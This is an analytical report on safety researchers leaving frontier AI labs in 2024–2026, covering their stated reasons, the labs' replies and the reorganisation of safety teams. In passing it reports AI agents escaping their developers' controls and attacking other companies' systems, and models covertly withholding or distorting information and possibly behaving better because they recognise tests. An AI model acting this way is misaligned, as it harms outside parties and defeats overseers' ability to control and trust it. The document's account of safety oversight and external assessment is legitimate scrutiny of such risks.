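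Forlini (2026) was a little unfair in complaining that Coxon did not answer the most essential question, what people are supposed to do about all this. Coxon wrote that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs on pacing more feasible, and that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He urged researchers still at the labs to use the moment to demand different conditions. He did not explain how to get China to agree, which is the harder part, but he told Mills that there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" about both OpenAI and China, and that it helped people to justify pressing ahead.

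The thread reached far more people than any earlier resignation. It had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports 6.1 million views for Leike's resignation post of May 2024, which he calls nearly identical to Coxon's, and about 1 million for Sharma's letter in its first 48 hours. He attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had turned against data centres in the months before Coxon posted. He also describes the "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more than Sharma or Leike.

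### What Hubinger and Marks confirmed

Coxon's former colleagues backed him publicly within a day, under their own names and while still working at Anthropic, which most of Leike's former colleagues at OpenAI had not done. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that "Jacob is correct here" and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes him adding that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

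Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote a longer thread in a personal capacity. He said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He said they continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. According to Marks, today's methods can nudge a model towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it. The plan, to the extent there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align current systems. OpenAI's Superalignment team proposed a similar plan in 2023.

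In these replies, Hubinger and Marks confirmed that staff are afraid, that they have no reliable method of alignment and that competition keeps them from stopping. Neither said that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Hubinger said nearly the opposite, and Marks explained that he works there because he hopes to make extinction less likely. Both had stayed at Anthropic, and they agreed with Coxon, who had left, about the danger but not about whether working there reduces it.

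Hubinger's 10% figure covers the next ten years, but paddo reported it as "this decade", which would leave less than half the time. It is a personal estimate of something that has never happened, and The Next Web points out that many serious researchers put the figure far lower. It isn't unusual, though. Nolan cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI.

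The replies are valuable because Hubinger and Marks had more to lose by agreeing with Coxon than by saying nothing. Hubinger was also describing the state of work he is responsible for, and his statement that there is no plan is better evidence about Anthropic than anything in Coxon's thread.

Anthropic itself did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*), and it had issued no corporate statement when The Next Web published its article on 9 September. According to paddo's blog, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, then wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". The remark is consistent with his 12 September essay, which called on the industry to slow down.

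### Shaya Zarkesh and the dropped pledge

Shaya Zarkesh's November 2026 letter is the most developed criticism of Anthropic by a former employee. Zarkesh accuses no one there of bad faith, and he believes that Anthropic chooses altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He argues that these good intentions are part of the problem.

Zarkesh starts from Anthropic's founding idea, that the world is better off if people who understand the risks of AGI are among those building it. Someone who believes this has an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead of its rivals, which makes it easier to justify giving up a safety principle whenever keeping it would mean falling behind. He says he gradually became disturbed by how high the bar seemed for any decision that risked Anthropic's position.

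As evidence, he describes how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. It then meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, as desirable. Each step is defensible on its own, but a company that had set out to stay behind the frontier has ended up pushing it forward.

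He gives two examples of competition overriding safety policies. The less serious one concerns zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company keeps no copy of what a business customer sends to a model or gets back. Anthropic decided to end the arrangement, then reversed its decision. Zero data retention presumably makes misuse harder to detect, but customers have good reasons for wanting privacy.

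The other example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's written rules for handling more dangerous models. Zarkesh says the company removed its commitment to pause progress unilaterally under certain conditions. The original policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to stop scaling up its models whenever its safety measures could not keep pace. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such general commitment. Anthropic now publishes safety goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and regular reports on the risks of its models. TIME reported that the company would delay development only if its leaders judged both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

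Zarkesh's description is accurate, though a narrow version of the pledge survives. Anthropic would not deny that competition was the reason, and the disagreement is about whether it was a good one. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argues that if careful developers stop and careless ones don't, the careless ones will set the pace and the world will be less safe.

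Anthropic's case has some force, since a pause by one lab would achieve little if its rivals took over its customers and researchers and released equally capable models a few months later. But the original pledge had value partly because it did not depend on anyone else, so outsiders could hold Anthropic to it. The new condition depends on Anthropic's own judgement of whether it is ahead, and in a close race a company can nearly always find some measure by which it is not. If Zarkesh is right that Anthropic's staff overstate the danger from rivals, they are also likely to overstate the disadvantages of pausing.

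Anthropic slowed some of its work in 2026 without being required to. It paused some evaluations after its models broke into other companies' systems, and Zarkesh credits it with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. These were real sacrifices, but the policy left their timing to Anthropic, and outsiders had no rule for judging whether it had slowed down soon enough.

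Zarkesh's doubts about Anthropic's overall effect on the world rest partly on the claim that it sped up the AI race by advancing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and helping Chinese developers through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Measuring any of these effects would require knowing what the other labs would have done without Anthropic. OpenAI and Google were competing hard before Anthropic became a serious rival, and any lab that sells access to a strong model exposes it to distillation.

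His argument about trust seems stronger. If Anthropic is racing because its rivals can't be trusted, its staff have an incentive to keep distrusting them. He worries that this will make it hard for Anthropic to accept any agreement on pacing that sets it back, because there will always be a reasonable objection to the details. Coxon had described the same "paranoia" about OpenAI and China two months earlier, which gives the claim some support from a second insider. But staff can have an incentive to distrust rivals and still be right to do so. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company that summer, which people outside Anthropic could also find alarming.

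Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly to the letter. Zarkesh also mentions that few people leave the company. If so, few former employees can support or contradict him. Those who remain have strong reasons to stay, since in September Anthropic was preparing for a stock-market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

### Google and Google DeepMind

Geoffrey Hinton announced his departure from Google on 1 May 2023, after about ten years there. He had thought that AI more capable than people was decades away, but had come to believe that it might arrive much sooner. When the New York Times ran the story, he wrote on Twitter that he had not left in order to criticise Google and that the company had acted very responsibly.

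Hinton's statement is unusual among the well-known exits because it does not accuse his employer. It covered Google's conduct only up to 2023. In 2025 he criticised the company for reversing its position on military uses of AI, according to Turner's longer essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). It would therefore be a mistake to quote the earlier remark as Hinton's settled view of Google.

Turner's resignation is the best documented from Google. In January 2026 he began objecting to Google's cloud contracts with the Department of Homeland Security. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Turner started trying to stop Google from accepting a deal without such limits. He organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, from about 250 colleagues. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support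 lethal autonomous weapons, and he signed a court brief backing Anthropic.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a board to review military contracts. The board would advise Dean and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, in private, but if the two overruled it, a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose this. Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they never did. The press reported on 27 April that Google had signed the Pentagon deal, and Turner left in June.

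Turner's complaint is easier to check than Coxon's because it compares Google's actions with its written promises. In 2018 Google published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing principles without that list. He has since maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles", according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, which Turner wrote under the pen name TurnTrout. Turner replies that Google cannot have dropped the list and kept its principles unchanged, and on the text of the principles he is plainly right. Hassabis could answer that the underlying aim, to do more good than harm, is the same, but a company can reconcile almost any contract with an aim that broad.

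Turner's account is weaker on why things happened. He thinks Google would have offered better terms if Dean had threatened to quit, but he declines to describe their private lunch, so readers can't tell what Dean was willing to do. Dean left Google that August. Turner added a note to the essay saying that no public information showed Dean had left because of the Pentagon deal.

Bilal Chughtai, who worked on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in London, announced his resignation on 14 September, six days after Coxon. He may have left earlier, since Mediafax's *IA „ne-ar putea ucide pe toți* reports that he worked there only until July. In a post that Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post* quotes, he wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that people might be running out of time to prevent it. He thought that companies might build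 superintelligent systems within a few years and that researchers were not on track to solve alignment by then.

Nearly all of Chughtai's statement is about the industry. His example of a loss of control came from OpenAI, and he criticised the companies as a group for their "manic race". He also said he was optimistic that people could navigate AI safely if the labs coordinated. According to DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* (2026), he planned to help more people work on reducing catastrophic risks. He had watched the technology develop from inside Google, but his statement does not show whether Google handled it better or worse than other labs.

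Josh Engels made a similar announcement two days before Chughtai's. According to DNA India, he turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI before joining METR. Nonprofits usually pay much less than labs, so the refusal suggests that he meant what he said about the danger. It also suggests that he thought he could do more good outside the labs.

Safety researchers who left Google have mostly been milder about their employer than those who left OpenAI, except over military work. One reason may be that Google's safety researchers are a small part of a huge, listed company, so they can presumably leave more easily without a quarrel, though also with less effect. The company also loses prominent people for reasons that seem to have little to do with safety, so a departure from DeepMind is not necessarily a warning. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer was leaving Google for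 a second time, and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, was going to Anthropic.

### xAI

The known safety departures from xAI came close together. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people had recently announced on X that they were leaving: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on the personality and behaviour of its chatbot, Grok. None gave a reason. By then, Grok was producing sexualised images of real people at users' request, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it that month.

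CNN's sources said Musk had long been unhappy about what he saw as excessive censorship of Grok, and that staff had repeatedly raised concerns about the content it produced. In February, as two of xAI's co-founders left, The Verge published harsher accounts from anonymous former employees. One said "safety is a dead org at xAI". Another said Musk was actively trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship.

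Anonymous former employees may exaggerate, and neither remark shows how many people were working on safety at the time, but both fit what outsiders could see. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without an accompanying safety report, which Samuel Marks and other researchers at rival labs called reckless. The images of early 2026 were a failure that ordinary safeguards are meant to prevent. The anonymous accounts therefore have more public evidence behind them than Sharma's hints about Anthropic did.

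Coxon and Zarkesh thought Anthropic took the danger seriously and raced anyway, whereas the former xAI employees described an owner who thought much of the safety work was not worth doing. If the xAI employees were right, the lack of named protests from xAI is not reassuring, because the people who care most about safety had little reason to join, and those who did were too few for their departures to be noticed. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who left in August 2025, said he was starting an investment firm that would support AI safety research, and he did not accuse xAI of anything.

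### Meta

No member of Meta's AI safety staff appears to have resigned publicly as Leike and Turner did. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to other AI work within the company. In October 2025 it laid off staff in the group that reviewed products for privacy and other risks, as it automated more of the checks. Those employees worked mainly on legal compliance, so they fit the definition of safety staff only loosely.

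Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and its best-known AI departure, left at the end of 2025 to found a start-up. Unlike researchers who left over safety concerns, he had argued for years that fears of extinction were misplaced and that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. A lab whose most prominent scientist held these views was unlikely to attract many researchers like Coxon or Chughtai. Researchers who feared a catastrophe could apply to Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind, which had teams devoted to preventing one.

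Contracts may also have played a part. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir in March 2025, eight years after leaving. Meta went to an arbitrator, who ordered her to stop promoting the book because her severance agreement barred her from disparaging the company. Although the book was mostly not about AI, a Meta researcher considering an open letter would probably have heard of the case and learned that the company was prepared to enforce such terms.

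## The reasons departing researchers give

Resignations from frontier labs can sound alike when the press covers several at once. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (February 2026) found a "throughline" of ethical concerns in several exits, including those of Zoë Hitzig and Mrinank Sharma. But Hitzig's objection to advertising had almost nothing in common with Sharma's unease, the cause of which was not specified.

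### Seven reasons

This section compares the reasons given by fifteen people who resigned from a frontier lab and publicly explained why, under their own names, between May 2024 and November 2026. Six had done so by January 2025, and nine did so in 2026. Their reasons fall into seven categories, and a person can give several.

| Reason | It counts if the leaver says that... | By Jan 2025 (6 people) | 2026 (9 people) |
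|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | safety work got too little compute, staff or time | 2 | 1 |
| Speed | the company puts launches ahead of care | 2 | 1 |
| Promises | the company went back on a commitment it had already made | 1 | 2 |
| Publishing | the company restricted what its researchers could publish | 2 | 0 |
| Distrust | they did not trust the company's leaders to be honest or responsible | 1 | 1 |
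| One decision | a particular decision, such as advertising or a military contract, drove them out | 0 | 3 |
| Race | frontier labs in general are on an unsafe course, or competition between them is the danger | 3 | 5 |

| Who and when | Lab | Resources | Speed | Promises | Publishing | Distrust | One decision | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI | x | x | | | | | |
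| Kokotajlo, May to Aug 2024 | OpenAI | | | x | x | x | | |
| Saunders, Sept 2024 | OpenAI | x | x | | | | | x |
| Brundage, Oct 2024 | OpenAI | | | | x | | | x |
| Campbell, late 2024 | OpenAI | | | | | | | |
| Adler, Jan 2025 | OpenAI | | | | | | | x |
| Sharma, Feb 2026 | Anthropic | | | | | | | |
| Hitzig, Feb 2026 | OpenAI | | | | | | x | |
| Kalinowski, Mar 2026 | OpenAI | | | | | | x | |
| Turner, July 2026 | Google DeepMind | | | x | | x | x | |
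| Coxon, Sept 2026 | Anthropic | | | | | | | x |
| Engels, Sept 2026 | Google DeepMind | | | | | | | x |
| Chughtai, Sept 2026 | Google DeepMind | | | | | | | x |
| Robinson, Oct 2026 | OpenAI | x | x | | | | | x |
| Zarkesh, Nov 2026 | Anthropic | | | x | | | | x |

Several of these marks are judgement calls. Hitzig expected OpenAI to abandon its promises about advertising, but that was a forecast, so it doesn't count as a broken promise. Coxon's remark that executives tone down their fears for the press doesn't count as distrust, because he offered it as proof that the fear is real and not as a complaint about their honesty. Robinson has a mark for resources because he wanted changes in staffing and said that he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes. The counts are so small that a different decision on any of the three would matter.

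Two people have no marks. TweakTown reported that Rosie Campbell wrote mainly about the loss of colleagues who had shaped OpenAI's culture, which fits none of the seven headings. Mrinank Sharma mentioned pressures he did not name and left the details in documents he could not share.

The fifteen leave out some researchers who could have been included. Gretchen Krueger listed things OpenAI should improve without saying what had gone wrong, and Richard Ngo said he had no single main reason. Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind over military work, but their reasons are known mostly from short press quotations. Including Kirsch and Liguori would raise the number of people citing a single decision in 2026 from three to five, the same as the number citing the race.

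A more serious problem is that all fifteen chose to speak. Nobody knows what reasons Johannes Heidecke or Lilian Weng would have given if they had wanted to criticise OpenAI, so the counts describe only the departing safety researchers who explain themselves in public. The counts probably also overstate the importance of the AI race as a reason for leaving. Someone who complains about compute may have to reveal confidential figures to be believed, whereas someone who warns about the whole industry reveals nothing confidential and offends no particular employer. This makes the race the easiest reason to give in public, though the people who give it may be sincere.

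### From one company to the whole race?

Three of the six early leavers blamed the industry or the race between companies, and so did five of the nine in 2026. Leike accused OpenAI and Coxon later accused the race, but the wider group shows little change over time. William Saunders told the Senate in September 2024 that the incentive to put rapid development first applied to the entire industry. Miles Brundage made a similar argument the next month. In January 2025, Steven Adler wrote in a post that Fortune quoted, "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today." Lichtenberg observes that others had voiced Coxon's warning, in one form or another, before him.

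Among the later leavers, Coxon, Robinson and Zarkesh still criticised the labs they had worked for, as well as the wider industry. Only Engels and Chughtai limited themselves to discussing the general danger.

The reasons changed in the middle of 2026. All five people who spoke from September onwards blamed the race, while none of the four who spoke between February and July did. The most likely cause is the attack on Hugging Face in July, which Coxon, Chughtai and Robinson all cited. But the other four also spoke after Coxon, whose thread had reached a very large audience within days. In Mint's extracts from his essay, Robinson wrote that he agreed with "other recently departed staff" that the companies are not careful enough. The five statements therefore seem to reflect a shared shift in opinion more than five independent judgments.

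The bigger difference between the two periods is in complaints about how a lab is run. Four of the six early leavers complained about resources, speed, broken promises, publishing or their leaders, but only three of the nine in 2026 did. The drop may be due more to where people worked than to any improvement. All six early leavers came from OpenAI, while the nine in 2026 included three each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All the objections to a specific decision date from 2026, probably because the decisions were new. OpenAI brought advertising to ChatGPT that year, and both OpenAI and Google signed classified contracts with the Pentagon.

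The reasons can also change as other people retell them. In his essay, Alex Turner blamed the Pentagon contract and Google's broken pledges. By September, Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* was reporting that he had stood down over concerns similar to Coxon's. Turner may well share those concerns, but he did not give them as his reason when he first explained his exit.

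### Facts, judgements and forecasts

Leike's thread mixes several kinds of claims. OpenAI's records could show whether his team struggled for compute, but whether safety culture had taken "a backseat to shiny products" is a judgement on which honest colleagues could disagree. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring 'safety culture'*, he also called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done, because people urgently need to learn how to control AI much smarter than themselves. That urgency depends on a forecast that such systems will arrive soon.

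In his best-known sentence, Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. This is a claim about what his colleagues think, but it is easy to misread as a claim about the danger itself. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) described the sentence and two colleagues' replies as a warning that AI could destroy humanity this decade. Colleagues such as Evan Hubinger could confirm that people at Anthropic hold this belief, but not that it is true.

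Outsiders could in principle check the ten claims below. The last column gives the state of each by early December 2026.

| Claim | Made by | State |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made staff sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing vested equity | Kokotajlo | Confirmed by company documents |
| The Superalignment team was short of compute | Leike | Unresolved, though anonymous sources support it |
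| OpenAI discouraged research on the risks of AGI | Kokotajlo | Unresolved; other leavers made similar complaints |
| Security gaps would have let hundreds of engineers steal GPT-4 | Saunders | Unresolved |
| Google dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance work | Turner | Confirmed by its published principles; Hassabis denies that the principles changed |
| Google never announced its Pentagon deal to staff | Turner | Unresolved |
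| Senior people at the labs privately fear that AI could kill everyone | Coxon | Confirmed at Anthropic by serving staff; unresolved elsewhere |
| OpenAI's agents broke out of its controls more than once | Robinson | Confirmed by OpenAI's own disclosures |
| OpenAI lacks staff with experience in aviation or nuclear safety | Robinson | Unresolved |
| Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally | Zarkesh | Confirmed by its published policy |

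Most of the confirmed claims rest on something the company had already published. Anyone can compare two versions of Anthropic's scaling policy, and Zarkesh added an explanation of how people inside came to accept the change. However, the public learned the terms of OpenAI's exit papers only after some departing staff refused to keep quiet about them.

The unresolved claims mostly concern what happened inside a lab, where the company holds the records. The evidence on compute has moved further against OpenAI since 2024. Tech Brew relays a New Yorker report that the Superalignment team got only around 1% to 2% of the company's compute, far below the promised 20%, and on its oldest hardware. This is still journalism based on sources, not an account from OpenAI, which could settle the matter by publishing the figures.

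Kokotajlo's complaint about research is harder to settle. He told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish work on the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. Brundage later complained about publishing limits in general, and The American Bazaar reported that Tom Cunningham made a similar complaint in his parting message in 2025. Three people in different jobs described much the same problem over about a year, which is fairly good evidence that it existed, but their accounts don't show how much research OpenAI held back or whether any of it was important.

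A few claims are narrower than they first appear. According to Bot Mutiny, Robinson wrote that he "never encountered a colleague" with experience of making aircraft fly safely or running reactors without meltdowns. OpenAI employs thousands of people, so they could include a former reactor engineer he never met. His point would still stand if that engineer had no part in launches. Turner says he learned of Google's deal at 11:45 pm through a Signal group. Thousands of his former colleagues would know whether Google had told them about it, so this is one of the riskier claims for him to invent.

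Turner also says he is guessing that Jeff Dean never threatened to resign over the Pentagon deal. Turner thinks such a threat would have won at least some binding terms. The inference is reasonable, but Google might have refused Dean too.

Statements about the race contain the fewest checkable facts, but they do contain some. Adler's remark that no lab can align advanced AI was a factual claim about the state of the science, and Hubinger said much the same of Anthropic more than a year later. In a post quoted by Asianet Newsable, Chughtai called present understanding of how to train systems that "deeply want what we want" extremely rudimentary. Researchers who disagree sharply about the odds of catastrophe can accept these claims and still differ in their forecasts of whether a solution will come in time.

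### What leavers praised

Many of the critics spoke well of the people they were leaving. Sharma thanked Anthropic for its "considerable kindness" and its willingness to make difficult decisions. Brundage wrote that OpenAI had offered to support his work after he left. Turner respected Dean for signing a court brief that probably made his position at Google awkward, but thought Dean's pledge against autonomous weapons obliged him to threaten to quit.

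Zarkesh gave the most generous and specific praise. He credited Anthropic, his former employer, with valuable alignment research, with precedents for transparency that other labs could follow, and with working with politicians on regulation. He also praised OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text, without any assurance that other labs would do the same. He called this "a true olive branch", though he allowed that a limit based on the measure might suit OpenAI. In a later part of the letter, relayed by the Chinese site ITHome, he admitted that he had been too prejudiced against Sam Altman. He had come to think that Anthropic's staff trusted OpenAI's leaders too little, whereas Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost trust in its leaders.

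Some of this praise is presumably courtesy, or caution about legal action by a former employer. Zarkesh's praise is more useful because others can check most of it, and because someone with a grudge would be unlikely to offer the company's best defence.

Praise for colleagues is also consistent with the argument about the race. Coxon thought the safety work at both labs was inadequate to the pressure it was under, but The Next Web points out that he did not call it fake. If capable, well-meaning people still end up racing, moving to another lab solves little, and Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. Leike, by contrast, had blamed OpenAI's priorities, so it made sense for him to continue the same work at Anthropic.

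## How the companies respond and what happens to the teams

Frontier labs rarely answer a departing researcher's criticisms point by point. More often they thank the person, defend the company's general record, announce a new safety body, or say nothing. After Jan Leike resigned, OpenAI did the first three within eleven days.

### Replies to the leavers

Sam Altman replied on 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation on X. He thanked Leike for his contributions to alignment research and safety culture, said he was very sad to see him go, and added, "he's right we have a lot more to do". Altman conceded that work remained, but he did not concede Leike's charge that OpenAI had put products first.

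Greg Brockman posted a longer reply the next day, signed by both men. They defended OpenAI's record, mentioning its early calls for international governance of AGI and its work to release GPT-4 safely. They also wrote that it was fine if the company's safety bar delayed a release, but they did not answer the complaint about compute.

The remark about delays is the easiest part to check, and the first evidence went against it. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o, released four days before Leike's thread, into about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 fits the remark better.

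On 28 May 2024, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Altman was one of the four directors on the committee, so he was helping to review his own management. The board also named five senior employees to it, including John Schulman, Lilian Weng, and Aleksander Madry, the head of preparedness. Within six months, Schulman and Weng had left OpenAI and Madry had moved to other work.

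In September 2024 OpenAI turned the committee into a board committee without Altman, led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it the power to delay a release. Before that, it would have been reasonable to dismiss the committee as public relations. It still exists, and some of OpenAI's outside assessors can now appeal to it.

Altman also answered Leike with promises. In August 2024, he restated the 20% compute pledge and announced that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, would get early access to OpenAI's next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. This outside testing is useful, but it doesn't give OpenAI's own safety researchers more compute.

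By early December 2026, Anthropic had apparently not publicly answered Shaya Zarkesh's letter of 26 November. A company may stay silent because it has no good answer, or because it does not want to draw more readers to a critical letter. Employees sometimes respond instead, as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks did when they agreed with much of what Jacob Coxon had said. OpenAI responded more harshly in October 2026, when it accused the three researchers it had dismissed of a breach of trust.

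### Where the work went

When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, it told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research. Schulman took over as scientific lead for alignment, then left in August. The team's members moved to other research groups, and many went to other employers.

OpenAI published several papers from the old team that summer. One described a method for identifying millions of concepts inside GPT-4, and another described CriticGPT, a model that helps people find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. Both list Leike as an author, so much of the work must have predated the closure. OpenAI did not suppress the team's results, but the papers are not evidence that it kept up the same effort.

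Later work is better evidence of that. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests, built with the nonprofit evaluator Apollo Research, for models that pretend to be aligned while pursuing another goal. The tests measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. After OpenAI trained two models to read and reason about a rule against scheming before acting, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that serious failures still occurred and that the models might be behaving better partly because they recognised the tests.

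Alignment research at OpenAI clearly continued after the Superalignment team was disbanded. It's harder to tell whether the company still has a dedicated effort to align systems much smarter than people, which was the team's purpose. The 2025 results concern models that people could still supervise, though the researchers were also preparing for more capable ones.

OpenAI split up Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team in October 2024. Its economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the rest joined other teams. Brundage wrote that he was working with Joshua Achiam to hand some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was building. The new team was meant to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, both to staff and to the public.

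The economists' work is the easiest to trace. In September 2025 they published a large study of how people use ChatGPT. Its seven authors included Tom Cunningham and Zoë Hitzig, who had both resigned by the following February, unhappy with the company for different reasons.

The projects that went to Mission Alignment are much harder to follow, because OpenAI disbanded that team too, in February 2026. Its six or seven members moved to other parts of the company, and Achiam became "chief futurist", a role studying how AI will change the world. OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation, which may be true, but some of the readiness work had now lost its team twice in 16 months. Mission Alignment does not appear to have published any substantial research, though it worked largely on internal communication and might not have been expected to.

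Meta also split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, moving most members to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company, but it does not appear to have named a single person to lead that work. A few weeks later it released Purple Llama, a set of safety tools that included a filter for harmful prompts and replies. The project was probably under way before the team members moved, though the product group may well have benefited from their arrival. The old team had also studied fairness in Meta's other products, and a group that builds chatbots has less reason to continue that work.

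### Heidecke's exit and the merger

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. Wired reported on 10 July 2026 that he was leaving. According to Stan, who relayed the report, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Stan calls the role new, though Weng held the same title when she left in 2024.

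Press reports differed on what would happen to Heidecke's job. Jackson Chen (2026) wrote in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace it. Stan reported that Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent successor. Jain was speaking for safety systems that September, so the post seems to have been kept, under an executive who also oversees research.

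Heidecke made no public complaint, and nobody has shown whether he left because of the merger or OpenAI reorganised because he was leaving. The attack on Hugging Face began the day after Wired's report, so the new structure is very unlikely to have caused it.

The argument for merging is that safety work has to happen where researchers build the models. A safety team that first sees a model shortly before release can add filters or ask for a delay, but it can't easily change how the model learned to behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them in deciding whether to continue or change a run. Safety staff can do this only if they work closely with the people in charge of training. The dispute over models that reason without writing down their steps is similar, because researchers choose a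 model's design long before anyone tests it for release.

The argument against putting one executive in charge of both research and safety is that safety loses an independent voice. That executive has to weigh one against the other, and may settle a disagreement before Altman or the board hears of it. Glaese's disagreement with Tomek Korbak over how much METR should see after the Hugging Face attack is a possible example. Secrecy and outside scrutiny were both legitimate concerns, but Glaese was in charge of both, and Korbak had less chance of winning the argument.

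OpenAI's history suggests that making a safety team separate is not enough. Superalignment had its own name, leaders and public budget, but it still lost its arguments over compute to the head of research. Its separate status would have helped more if it had controlled its own chips or had a dependable way to appeal to the board. Large American banks have something like that route to the board, because federal rules require a bank's chief risk officer to report to a board committee as well as to the chief executive.

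OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could play that part. But when OpenAI made it independent, the company said its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests, and those leaders now include the person responsible for research. Giving Jain or her successor a regular private meeting with the committee would answer much of the objection without undoing the merger.

The merged organisation has produced safety work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The documentation requirement would be stricter than checking a model only before release, and it suits a structure in which safety staff work beside the people who train models. About three days after the paper was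 published, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, who co-led its work on safety cases.

### The November 2026 assessors

Outside assessors could restore some of the independence that a merger removes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company has used outsiders to test its frontier models and check its claims about them. An embedded assessor works inside the lab with access to internal systems and records, and can therefore also study how a company trains and monitors its models.

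On 12 September 2026 Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access for such assessors. OpenAI named the first four on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack the same day, but the announcement was not a reaction to the lawsuit, since Transluce's own account of the terms was dated 13 November.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
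|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses the staff it may interview and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or feasibility |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
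| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

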